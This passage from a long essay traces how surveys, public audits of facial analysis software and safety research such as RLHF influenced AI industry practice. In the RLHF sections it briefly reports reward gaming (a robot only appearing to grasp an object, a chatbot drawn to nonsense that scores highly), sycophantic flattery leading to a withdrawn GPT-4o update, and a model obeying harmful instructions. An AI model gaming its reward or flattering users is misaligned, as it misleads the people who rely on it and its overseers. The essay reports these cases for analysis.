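| O'Donovan and colleagues | AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |
| Bao and colleagues | AI has high risks and high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Pew | AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
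| Loakman and Lin | AI's effect on society today is negative | 46% | 83% |

Researchers are more hopeful than the public in all four surveys, but they still see danger. The largest group of scientists in Bao's study expected both high risks and high benefits, and Pew found that experts and the public both wanted more regulation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held this view in an October 2026 poll. Many researchers seem to agree. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40% wanted to slow down the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt.

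Loakman and Lin's practitioners were far more pessimistic than the UCL researchers. The two surveys asked different questions, and Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, so their 76 practitioners may not be typical. Close to half of them disliked the overall effect of their field but still worked in it. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners who think AI harms society may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction, though the survey didn't test this.

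O'Donovan and colleagues also think their results support the idea that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it, as in MacKenzie's certainty trough. The survey is weak evidence for this because it had no separate group of managers or investors to compare with the researchers.

None of these surveys shows what staff at the leading AI laboratories believe. The 23% of researchers in the UCL team's survey who work outside universities and research organisations include civil servants and people at any kind of company, and the results don't separate OpenAI or Anthropic from other companies. The team also found its researchers through their published papers, so it would have missed laboratory staff who don't publish. Some laboratory staff have stated their views publicly, but they are not a random sample of their colleagues. One of them, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger,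 put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

### What gets in the way at work

A researcher's worries may have little effect on the system she builds. O'Donovan and colleagues concede that private capital or national security may matter more, and they call for research on how researchers' values end up in AI systems. Several studies have approached the question by asking practitioners about their work.

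Kenneth Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 more, about what teams needed to make their systems fairer. Teams often discovered serious unfairness only after release, for instance when customers complained. Many wanted help collecting better data, but academic researchers had mostly offered algorithms for correcting biased models. A team could therefore take the problem seriously and still find little in the research to use.

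Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence that public pressure matters. They interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations and found that most of the organisations were reactive, acting under outside pressure, such as from the media or regulators. But the interviewees described how their organisations generally behaved, so the study can't link a particular news story to a particular change in a model. The interviewees also said that their organisations seldom rewarded work on responsible AI, because the usual performance measures didn't account for it.

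Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed about 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Three things got in their way:

- **Launch dates.** Product teams worked towards releases, and an ethical review could delay one.
- **Metrics.** Companies rewarded what they could count. Suppose a manager's bonus depends on the number of weekly users in June. She can work out how many users a three-week safety test would cost her, but nobody can give her a figure for the harm it would prevent.
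- **Reorganisations.** Ethics staff relied on personal relationships with product teams, and lost them whenever the company moved people around.

Workers also took a personal risk when they raised a problem. This helps explain why a company can publish sincere principles that its product teams rarely follow.

David Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, many of whom didn't work on AI, about their ethical concerns and what they did about them. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Most people easily recognised problems, but even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't get them fixed, because they feared for their jobs or their employer profited from leaving things as they were. An engineer convinced by a newspaper article would therefore still need someone with the authority to delay the release.

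### How a warning gets written

Companies and universities pay online workers to label hate speech or to get a model to produce harmful text, and the material can be distressing. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) examines one small safety norm, warning these workers about the material. It draws on interviews with 23 people who design such tasks, 16 in industry and seven in universities, about how they decided whether to give a warning.

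Much of what the designers knew came from the people around them. A supervisor had given one industry designer a template with a warning in it, and the designer reused it unchanged. Academic designers thought about peer reviewers, who could keep a paper out of a conference, and one described adding a vague warning to head off their objections. Complaints also mattered, and one designer remembered emails from workers who had felt unprepared and asked for warnings in future.

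Enforcement was weak. Only one designer described a department that checked every part of a task before it went live. Another said the company had guidelines but would not discipline anyone for ignoring them. Concern about speed also discouraged protecting workers, since two designers feared that screening out vulnerable people would leave them with too few workers and delay their projects.

Some designers had a more practical reason to include warnings. They thought workers who knew what to expect would pay more attention and produce better data. Others worried that a warning would bias the answers. If the first group is right, warnings could spread among designers who care mostly about results, because they improve the data.

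Written rules may have little effect unless a supervisor or reviewer enforces them. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, affects software developers' decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that each called for an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the code and did not mention it to a control group. They found no difference between the groups' decisions.

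With only 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and deciding what to do in a scenario is easier than objecting to a real release. It also tested only the effect of reading a general document once. A code might have more influence if reviewers always asked about it. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that reading a well-argued essay will change what engineers do, since such an essay is usually no more specific than a code of ethics and has no professional body behind it.

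A company's written policy can also be a poor guide to what its staff do. Among the practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey who used AI tools at work, 55% did so without their employer's endorsement or recommendation.

### What people can't report about themselves

Interviews are a good way to find obstacles, because a practitioner knows if her manager refused to move a launch date and may be the only person willing to say so. Interviews are much less reliable for tracing where an idea came from.

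In an experiment they described in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. An engineer may be just as wrong about whether years of headlines have affected her idea of a sensible test.

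The choice of interviewees also matters, because Ali and colleagues spoke to people whose job was ethics, and they have more reason than most to notice when a company neglects it. People may also prefer to credit their own conscience for a change that a lawyer demanded. Qian and colleagues asked about warnings, platforms and workers, so the absence of newspapers from their list of influences doesn't prove that newspapers had no influence.

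Influence can also be second-hand. The supervisor who passed on the template may have written the warning after reading a newspaper story about traumatised content moderators, or may have copied it from a previous employer. In either case, the designer who reused it would truthfully say that it came from the boss.

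## Facial analysis, 2018 to 2020: public audits and the error rates that fell

Practitioners may not know where an idea came from, but outsiders can sometimes test a product before and after public criticism and see what changed. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported the first of two such tests, on software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research. Microsoft's software was among the products they tested.

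Guessing gender is a different task from facial recognition, which tries to identify the person in the picture. Several companies sold both to customers who built them into their own programs.

### What the first audit measured

Developers of face software already had test sets, but these included few darker-skinned women. IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015, covered 500 people, of whom 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A classifier that got a third of those 22 wrong would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy, which a developer could easily attribute to bad photographs.

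Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist labelled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical scale of six skin types. The researchers divided the faces into four groups by gender and skin type, counting the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table shows the percentage of faces in each group whose gender the classifiers got wrong.

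| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Microsoft's gender classifier had an overall error rate of only 6.3%, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women as men.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so photo quality might have explained the gap in error rates. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru analysed the South African portraits separately, because they were of good quality and included both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned members of parliament. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and no one else. Photo quality therefore can't explain the whole gap. Skin colour may not be the direct cause either, since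 the training data may also have lacked these women's face shapes or hairstyles.

### The same portraits in 2018

Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms, 25 of them on search engines. Researchers know much less about what audits achieve. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tried to find out by running the parliamentarians' portraits through the three classifiers again on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon, whose face software some police forces used, and Kairos, a small firm whose founder had publicly welcomed the first audit.

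| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker women, 2017 (%) | Error on darker women, 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | yes | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | yes | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | no | unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon | no | unknown | 31.4 |

This comes close to an experiment, with the named companies as the treated group and the other two as controls. Of the about 271 darker-skinned women in the portraits, Microsoft's classifier got roughly 56 wrong in 2017 and four in 2018, while Amazon's got 85 wrong in 2018.

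A proper estimate of the audit's effect would subtract Amazon's improvement over those fifteen months from Microsoft's improvement of 19.3 points. Nobody measured Amazon's error rate in 2017, so one has to guess how much it improved. If its classifier hadn't improved at all, the audit could account for all 19.3 points. If its error rate had started at 41%, Amazon would have improved half as much as Microsoft without any audit, and the estimate would halve. The estimate would fall to zero if Amazon had started at 50.7%, mistaking more than half of darker-skinned women for men. None of the three classifiers tested in 2017 had an error rate close to that, so general progress in the industry probably doesn't explain all of Microsoft's improvement.

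The comparison has other weaknesses. Raji and Buolamwini did not pick Amazon and Kairos at random, and companies differ in how much they spend on face software. The three named companies could also have tuned their classifiers to this kind of portrait. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the 2018 paper described the collection well enough for a company to rebuild it.

### Who knew what, and when

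Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed their disclosure method from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program tell its maker before the public, so that the maker has time to fix it. They sent their paper, with the companies' names removed, to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii on 19 December 2017. The *New York Times* named the companies when it reported the results on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the results at a conference two weeks later.

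IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice and two weeks after the newspaper story. Microsoft took 189 days and Megvii 190.

IBM had started even earlier. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of its Watson AI system, told the MIT Media Lab in February 2018 that his team had been working on the new model for eight to nine months, which puts the start around June 2017, half a year before the notice. He said the model wasn't "specifically a response to her paper", though the team had used it to address Buolamwini's questions and had tried it on her benchmark. Puri had a reason to play down the audit, because his account made IBM look as if it had found the problem by itself. But he described collecting half a million balanced images and training a different neural network on them, and two weeks is very little time for that. The newspaper is very unlikely to have caused IBM's new model,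 though the notice may have affected how the team tested it.

IBM's own figures were also too favourable. It reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its classifier was at least 99% confident.

The audit's influence is easier to see at Microsoft, which cited the study when it announced its update on 26 June 2018. Microsoft claimed to have cut errors for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20, and said that a system can only be as good as its training data. Its engineers had changed both the data and the tests. *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (Corbett and Vanian, 2018) reported the update in Fortune alongside the audit's figure of 20.8%, so Microsoft got publicity for both the fault and the repair. Megvii doesn't seem to have replied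 in English, but Raji and Buolamwini did not search the Chinese press.

The three named companies had received a private warning, a measurement of their own products and bad press, and comparing them with Amazon and Kairos can't separate the effects of each. Microsoft also had a personal tie to the audit through Gebru's job there. Kairos provides weak evidence about the effect of publicity alone. Its founder knew about the first audit and took it seriously, but in August 2018 the company's classifier still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Perhaps a general warning was less useful than a list of the company's own errors, or perhaps a small company needed more time.

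### The tasks that nobody had audited

By 2019 Amazon was no longer a control, because Raji and Buolamwini had published its error rate. That October, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Amazon and Microsoft again for *Saving Face*, along with Clarifai, whose gender classification no one had publicly audited before. Four of the six researchers worked at Google, a competitor, but they released their photographs and code for others to check.

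They used 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, with 20 photographs of each. In gender classification, Microsoft's gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points, or one photograph out of 400. Amazon's gap was 0.50 points. Clarifai's was 19.10 points, and its classifier did best on lighter-skinned men and worst on darker-skinned women, the same pattern as in 2017.

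Amazon's half a point is not directly comparable with its 31% error rate on the parliamentarians, because celebrities are easier to photograph well than most people. The comparison with Clarifai is fairer because both companies' systems were tested on the same pictures. The results on the new photographs also make it less likely that Microsoft had merely tuned its classifier to official portraits.

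The companies also sold software that guessed age, and the researchers counted a guess as correct if it was within eight years of the person's true age. Microsoft's gap was 29.47 points and Amazon's was 29.10, and both were again least accurate for darker-skinned women. Clarifai's gap was smaller, at 11.21 points, but its guesses were correct only 55% of the time overall.

Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that someone has publicly tested. The figures fit this well. If Microsoft had improved its face software generally, by adding darker-skinned women to all its training data, its age estimates would probably have improved somewhat too. But age is harder to guess than gender, and no one knows how large the gap in age accuracy was before 2018, so it may have narrowed since.

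Fixing one harm could also cause another. IBM built a new dataset, Diversity in Faces, from photographs that Flickr users had licensed for reuse. Raji and colleagues point out that neither the users nor the people in the photographs had agreed to their use in a facial recognition dataset.

### Three companies stop selling to the police

A more accurate classifier did not satisfy critics who objected to the use of the technology. In spring 2019, after the second audit, about 45 researchers from companies and universities signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition, its face software, to law enforcement, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*.

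Amazon rejected the criticism, arguing that the audit had tested gender classification, while police used the software to match faces. The two tasks do differ, but tests of face matching also found racial disparities. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face-matching algorithms. Amazon had not submitted its own. Many of the tested algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white.

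Amazon kept selling to the police for more than a year after the letter. On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against racism and police violence spread across the United States. IBM announced on 8 June that it was leaving the general facial recognition business, and shut down its service. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year on 10 June. A day later Microsoft, which said it was not selling facial recognition to American police departments, promised not to start until a federal law governed the technology's use.

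The protests very probably determined the timing, because the audits and the researchers' letter had been public for at least a year before three rivals acted within four days. The audits may still help explain why the companies chose facial recognition out of everything they sold to governments. Civil rights groups and members of Congress had been citing the error rates since 2018, and San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had already restricted the technology. In its short statement, Amazon said only that Congress might use the year to write rules, and didn't mention the protests or the audits. Money may also have influenced IBM, since CNBC reported that facial recognition brought the company little revenue.

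The suspensions outlasted the protests. Amazon extended its own indefinitely in May 2021 and later wrote it into its service terms, which bar police departments from comparing faces in criminal investigations but allow searches for missing people. Microsoft kept its ban and in 2024 also barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's exit was only partial. In 2023 it took a contract to build a biometric matching system for the British Home Office, and defended this by saying that it had given up general-purpose facial recognition and opposed mass surveillance. American police could still buy from other suppliers, such as Clearview AI, so the three companies' decisions changed who sold the software more than whether police had it.

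In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the functions that estimated gender and age from its face service. The dispute had started over the gender classifier, which Microsoft had spent months improving for darker-skinned women four years earlier.

### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Facial analysis is one famous case. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 campaigns to get rid of an algorithm, in fields such as policing, hiring, health care and welfare. Sixteen took place outside the United States. By the time of the study, the organisations responsible had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using the others.

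The researchers built a timeline for each case and divided the events into six phases, though a campaign could return to an earlier one:

1. **Discovery:** somebody notices the harm and begins to object.
2. **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence about how the system works.
3. **Dissemination:** they spread what they have found.
4. **Dialogue:** critics and the system's owners argue over it.
5. **Decision:** the owner, or an authority above it, decides what to do.
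6. **Death:** the system goes out of use.

In one case, Arkansas introduced an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people would receive through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Many lost hours they depended on. One wrote to the state asking it to turn off the algorithm and go back to assessments by people, and nobody there could explain why the hours had gone down. News coverage helped the campaign, but officials resisted until a state court, which had the power to make them stop, ruled the algorithm invalid. The whole process took three years.

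A chatbot can be withdrawn much faster. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took its chatbot Tessa offline within days after a user posted the dieting advice it had given her. She could show the fault without inside information, as could the users whose complaints led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. By contrast, someone whose care hours are reduced may not know that an algorithm is involved.

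Johnson and colleagues compared systems that were abandoned within days with those that took months or years. Factors that made a difference included public awareness of the algorithm, public access to it, the visibility of the criticism, how the system worked, the regulations that applied to it, and the customers its owner was selling to. Amazon's suspension fits the last factor, since a company that sells mostly to shops and offices loses little revenue by giving up police departments.

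The researchers started from cases they knew, searched databases of AI incidents, and kept those with enough public documents to reconstruct the events. This method favours campaigns that attracted journalists or ended in court, so 24 out of 40 is not the success rate of such campaigns in general. It also makes the effect of publicity hard to judge, because a campaign that nobody reported was unlikely to enter the sample, whether it failed or succeeded.

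Johnson and colleagues had to take the reasons for each decision from the same public documents. They suspect that organisations also had reasons that no public source named, such as pressure from shareholders or financial projections. An organisation that was about to drop an unprofitable system anyway could still tell newspapers that it had listened to critics. A company that cancelled a system because one of its engineers objected, before any outsider had heard of it, would probably not appear among the 40.

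## Learning from human feedback: a safety method that became standard practice

Microsoft improved its gender classifier after outsiders had measured its errors. By contrast, safety researchers inside OpenAI and DeepMind introduced their version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, when neither company had a chatbot to sell. Product teams adopted the method about five years later, and almost every modern chatbot is now trained with it.

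### A goal that is easier to recognise than to write down

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. This suits games, which come with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) aimed to extend the method to tasks that nobody knows how to score, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A robot that got a point for every dish it removed from a table might push the dishes onto the floor.

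They linked this difficulty to the larger worry that AI systems would pursue objectives that don't match what people value. The works they cited included *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that advanced AI could end humanity.

People can often recognise good behaviour even if they can't define it. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers used this ability to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They showed a person pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand, but the backflip it produced was less elegant.

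OpenAI counted this as safety work because a slightly wrong hand-written goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), also placed the project within the company's safety research, and called for open collaboration so that as many people as possible would adopt best practices. The press also described the project as safety work, for instance in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017).

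The method already had a weakness. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to help the raters judge depth.

Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, had expected this kind of trouble. In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalled wanting a basic working version of the method so that researchers could study how it failed and develop something better. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical.

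### How the method works

Suppose a pupil asks the school chatbot from the earlier example how to lose five kilograms in a week. The chatbot writes two answers. Answer A explains the danger and suggests seeing the school nurse, while answer B sets out a starvation diet. Raters read many pairs like this and choose the better answer in each, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to give consistent marks out of ten.

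Training involves far too many answers for people to read them all. The developers therefore fit a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and turns two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(r) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. If A scores 1.5 and B scores −0.5, the formula gives 4.48 / (4.48 + 0.61), so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A 88% of the time. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings. During fitting, an algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The correction is much larger when a rater picks B, which had a predicted probability of only 12%, than when a rater picks A.

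The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. But the reward model is reliable only for the kinds of answer that raters have compared, and the chatbot may stumble on odd text that scores highly by mistake. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, dealt with this by subtracting a penalty, which they took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues:

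R = r(answer) − β × log(new probability / original probability)

The original probability is how likely the chatbot was to give that answer before this stage of training, and the new probability is how likely it is now. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average R is highest when the new probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β).

Suppose there are only three possible answers. Answer C repeats "see the nurse" forty times, and the reward model, which wasn't trained on anything like it, wrongly gives it a score of 4.

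| Answer | Reward score | Original probability | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warning and nurse | 1.5 | 20% | 65% | 43% |
| B: starvation diet | −0.5 | 80% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| C: repeated phrase | 4 | 0.0001% | 0.004% | 57% |

With the strong penalty, the chatbot still recommends starvation a third of the time. With the weak penalty, it almost never does, but more than half of its answers are nonsense. A value of 0.5 would do better than either, giving A 93% of the time and C less than 0.1%. Real chatbots can write far more than three answers, so the algorithm repeatedly samples some, scores them and adjusts the weights a little.

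The penalty can't correct errors in the raters' judgements. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 judgements of summaries, and it mostly copied whole sentences from the original text. They had told raters to mark down inaccuracy but not copying, and some raters seemed to treat copied text as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

### From summaries to chatbots

OpenAI's researchers then worked more closely with their raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. Part of the advantage of feedback training came from longer summaries, but after the researchers adjusted for length,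 raters still preferred the summaries of a larger feedback-trained model about 65% of the time. The researchers were motivated partly by long-term concerns about misaligned AI, and they released 64,832 of the comparisons for others to use.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, to create InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first answered requests to give the model examples to imitate, then ranked the model's answers to train a reward model. Most of the requests came from customers who had tried an earlier version of InstructGPT, trained only on example answers. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

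GPT-3 was a text predictor that often continued an instruction instead of following it, so judges could prefer the small model even if it didn't know more. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was first shown a few examples of good answers. The judges may also have been biased, because they came from the team whose preferences had trained the model, but a separate group of raters had much the same preferences.

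The safety results were mixed. On tasks where answers should have used only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no less toxic, and when told to be toxic it was much more so. Its answers were no less biased than GPT-3's.

The method reached other companies partly because people changed jobs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had worked on the 2017 paper, co-founded Anthropic in 2021. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected fresh judgements and updated their models every week. Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he helped lead the InstructGPT team. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's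 larger effort to use feedback on language models, moved to DeepMind and worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with human feedback and described in 2022.

Anthropic soon replaced some of the human judgements with a model's. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), its researchers wrote a set of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer, and asked a model to criticise and rewrite its own replies to harmful requests. They then trained it to imitate the rewritten replies. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and the researchers used its choices to train the reward model on harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. The researchers wanted to learn how AI could help supervise AI, and to stop their assistant from avoiding awkward questions. They also wanted rules that were easier to read and that they could change without paying for new human labels.

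OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, having trained it in much the same way as InstructGPT. By then a company could hire someone who had used the method or follow the papers. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) made the method even easier to copy. Meta released models of 7 to 70 billion parameters for download and described in detail how it had trained them to be helpful and safe, using separate reward models for the two goals. A developer with no personal link to OpenAI or Anthropic could now start from a model already trained with RLHF.

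### What remains of the method in 2026

Post-training has changed a good deal since then. In 2023 researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which does not need a separate reward model. In the table above, with β at 1, the probability of A rose by a factor of 3.24 and that of B fell to 0.44 of its original value. The difference between the logarithms of those two factors is 2, which equals the gap between the reward scores. The chatbot's own probabilities can therefore replace the scores, and developers can fit the preference formula to the chatbot directly. Meta switched to this method for Llama 3 in 2024.

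A larger change came with models that reason at length before they answer. Developers train them heavily on problems that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test, so raters don't need to compare the answers. But a program can't check qualities such as whether a reply to a grieving user is kind. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1 reasoning model using automatic checks for mathematics and code, and reward models based on human preferences for more general requests.

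The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still calls RLHF the principal way to fine-tune AI models, but warns that human approval is a flawed stand-in for good behaviour. The preference formula and the idea of a penalty for drifting have lasted better than the 2022 procedure in which contractors ranked nearly everything.

### Why companies adopted it

The first researchers worked on the method because they were concerned about future AI, and they said so at the time, before the method had any commercial value. That concern doesn't explain why so many companies with different views of the danger now use it.

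Usefulness is a better explanation for why feedback training became standard practice. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. For their customers' requests, they thought spending more on alignment would be more cost-effective than training a larger model. They also worried that companies might not adopt a safety technique that made models much less capable, a loss they called an "alignment tax". Feedback training had made their model worse at some standard tests, but they recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original text prediction. Bai and colleagues found that their own feedback training improved results on almost all language tests.

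RLHF was developed as a safety method, but companies adopted it because customers preferred the answers it produced. A product manager could see that preference without knowing Bostrom's arguments about AI risk.

Customers' preferences would probably have led someone else to the method eventually. Academics had used human ratings and rankings in reinforcement learning since at least 2011, and Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser on human ratings at about the same time as Ziegler's team. The safety researchers probably brought the method forward by some years and made the first convincing large demonstrations. Because others were also interested, their work affected the final outcome less than it otherwise would have.

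Public debate may have influenced both the start and the later use of RLHF. The 2017 researchers cited a popular book about extinction, though a citation doesn't prove the book changed their work. Companies also had good reason to fear offensive chatbots. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users got it to post racist messages. Meta took down the public demo of its science model Galactica in November 2022, after about three days of criticism and two weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

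InstructGPT is only weak evidence that such scandals drove the adoption of RLHF. Raters did flag sexual or violent content and answers unsuitable for a customer assistant. But during training the researchers put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and the model usually obeyed harmful instructions. A company whose main fear was another Tay would probably have started by training the model to refuse such instructions. Developers put more weight on refusals in Anthropic's assistant and ChatGPT later in 2022, so public criticism may have influenced what companies taught their models with RLHF more than their decision to use it.

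### Whether it helped safety

Critics say that RLHF made AI more dangerous by making it easier to sell. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued this in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He said that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought about $10 billion in extra investment. Christiano replied that it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its users and made it easy for many people to try, when most of them hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

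A comparison of two OpenAI models provides a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that raters had scored highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. But the models may also have differed in their pretraining data, and because both used human ratings, comparing them can't isolate the contribution of human feedback as a whole.

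Habryka thought Microsoft's Sydney chatbot was better evidence. If Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF, as another commenter guessed, its bad behaviour showed that the simpler method couldn't produce a chatbot fit to sell. Others blamed poor training data. Neither side could settle the question from outside Microsoft.

They also disagreed about whether other companies would have developed RLHF anyway. Habryka said he would be more convinced by examples from teams with no connection to Christiano's work. Sparrow doesn't meet that standard, because Irving had come from OpenAI. Christiano guessed that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought the release had brought it forward by eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates rest on other guesses, but even the higher one is only a few months.

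Another reader argued that if others would have built RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing useful work sooner has value even if someone else would have done it later, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He also feared that holding the method back would only have hidden how capable the models were, leading to a more sudden jump later. But his argument about timing also applies to the harm, because an earlier start gives competitors more time to race.

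Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, raised a different problem, which is that a better score on a safety test may only reflect a more capable model. They combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely safety tests ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order, and they treated anything below 40% as low. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common measures of how well a model matches human preferences, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1%. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the preference measures were hard to distinguish from capability tests. About half of the safety tests had this problem. A company could train a larger model, score better on such a test and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and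 colleagues call "safetywashing".

They also describe "safety by association", in which work counts as safety research because a safety team did it. Christiano similarly warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

The correlations don't show that RLHF has no effect on safety, because all 26 models had some fine-tuning and comparing them can't reveal what it added. Ouyang and colleagues compared models of the same design, which makes the fall in invented information much harder to attribute to model size. But Ren and colleagues found that some of the best models without chat training beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence that a developer has done any safety work.

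Some faults don't go away as models improve. Models' capability mostly had little connection with their scores on tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. More capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, repeating the user's preferred answer more often. Training on human approval can encourage this. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained of flattery.

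## Impact statements and model cards: rules researchers made for one another

RLHF spread because customers preferred the answers it produced. Researchers get no such reward for describing the harm their work might do, so they need another reason to do it. The organisers of one leading conference made such descriptions compulsory in 2020. Model cards, short documents describing what a model is for and where it fails, began as a voluntary practice.

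### A compulsory paragraph

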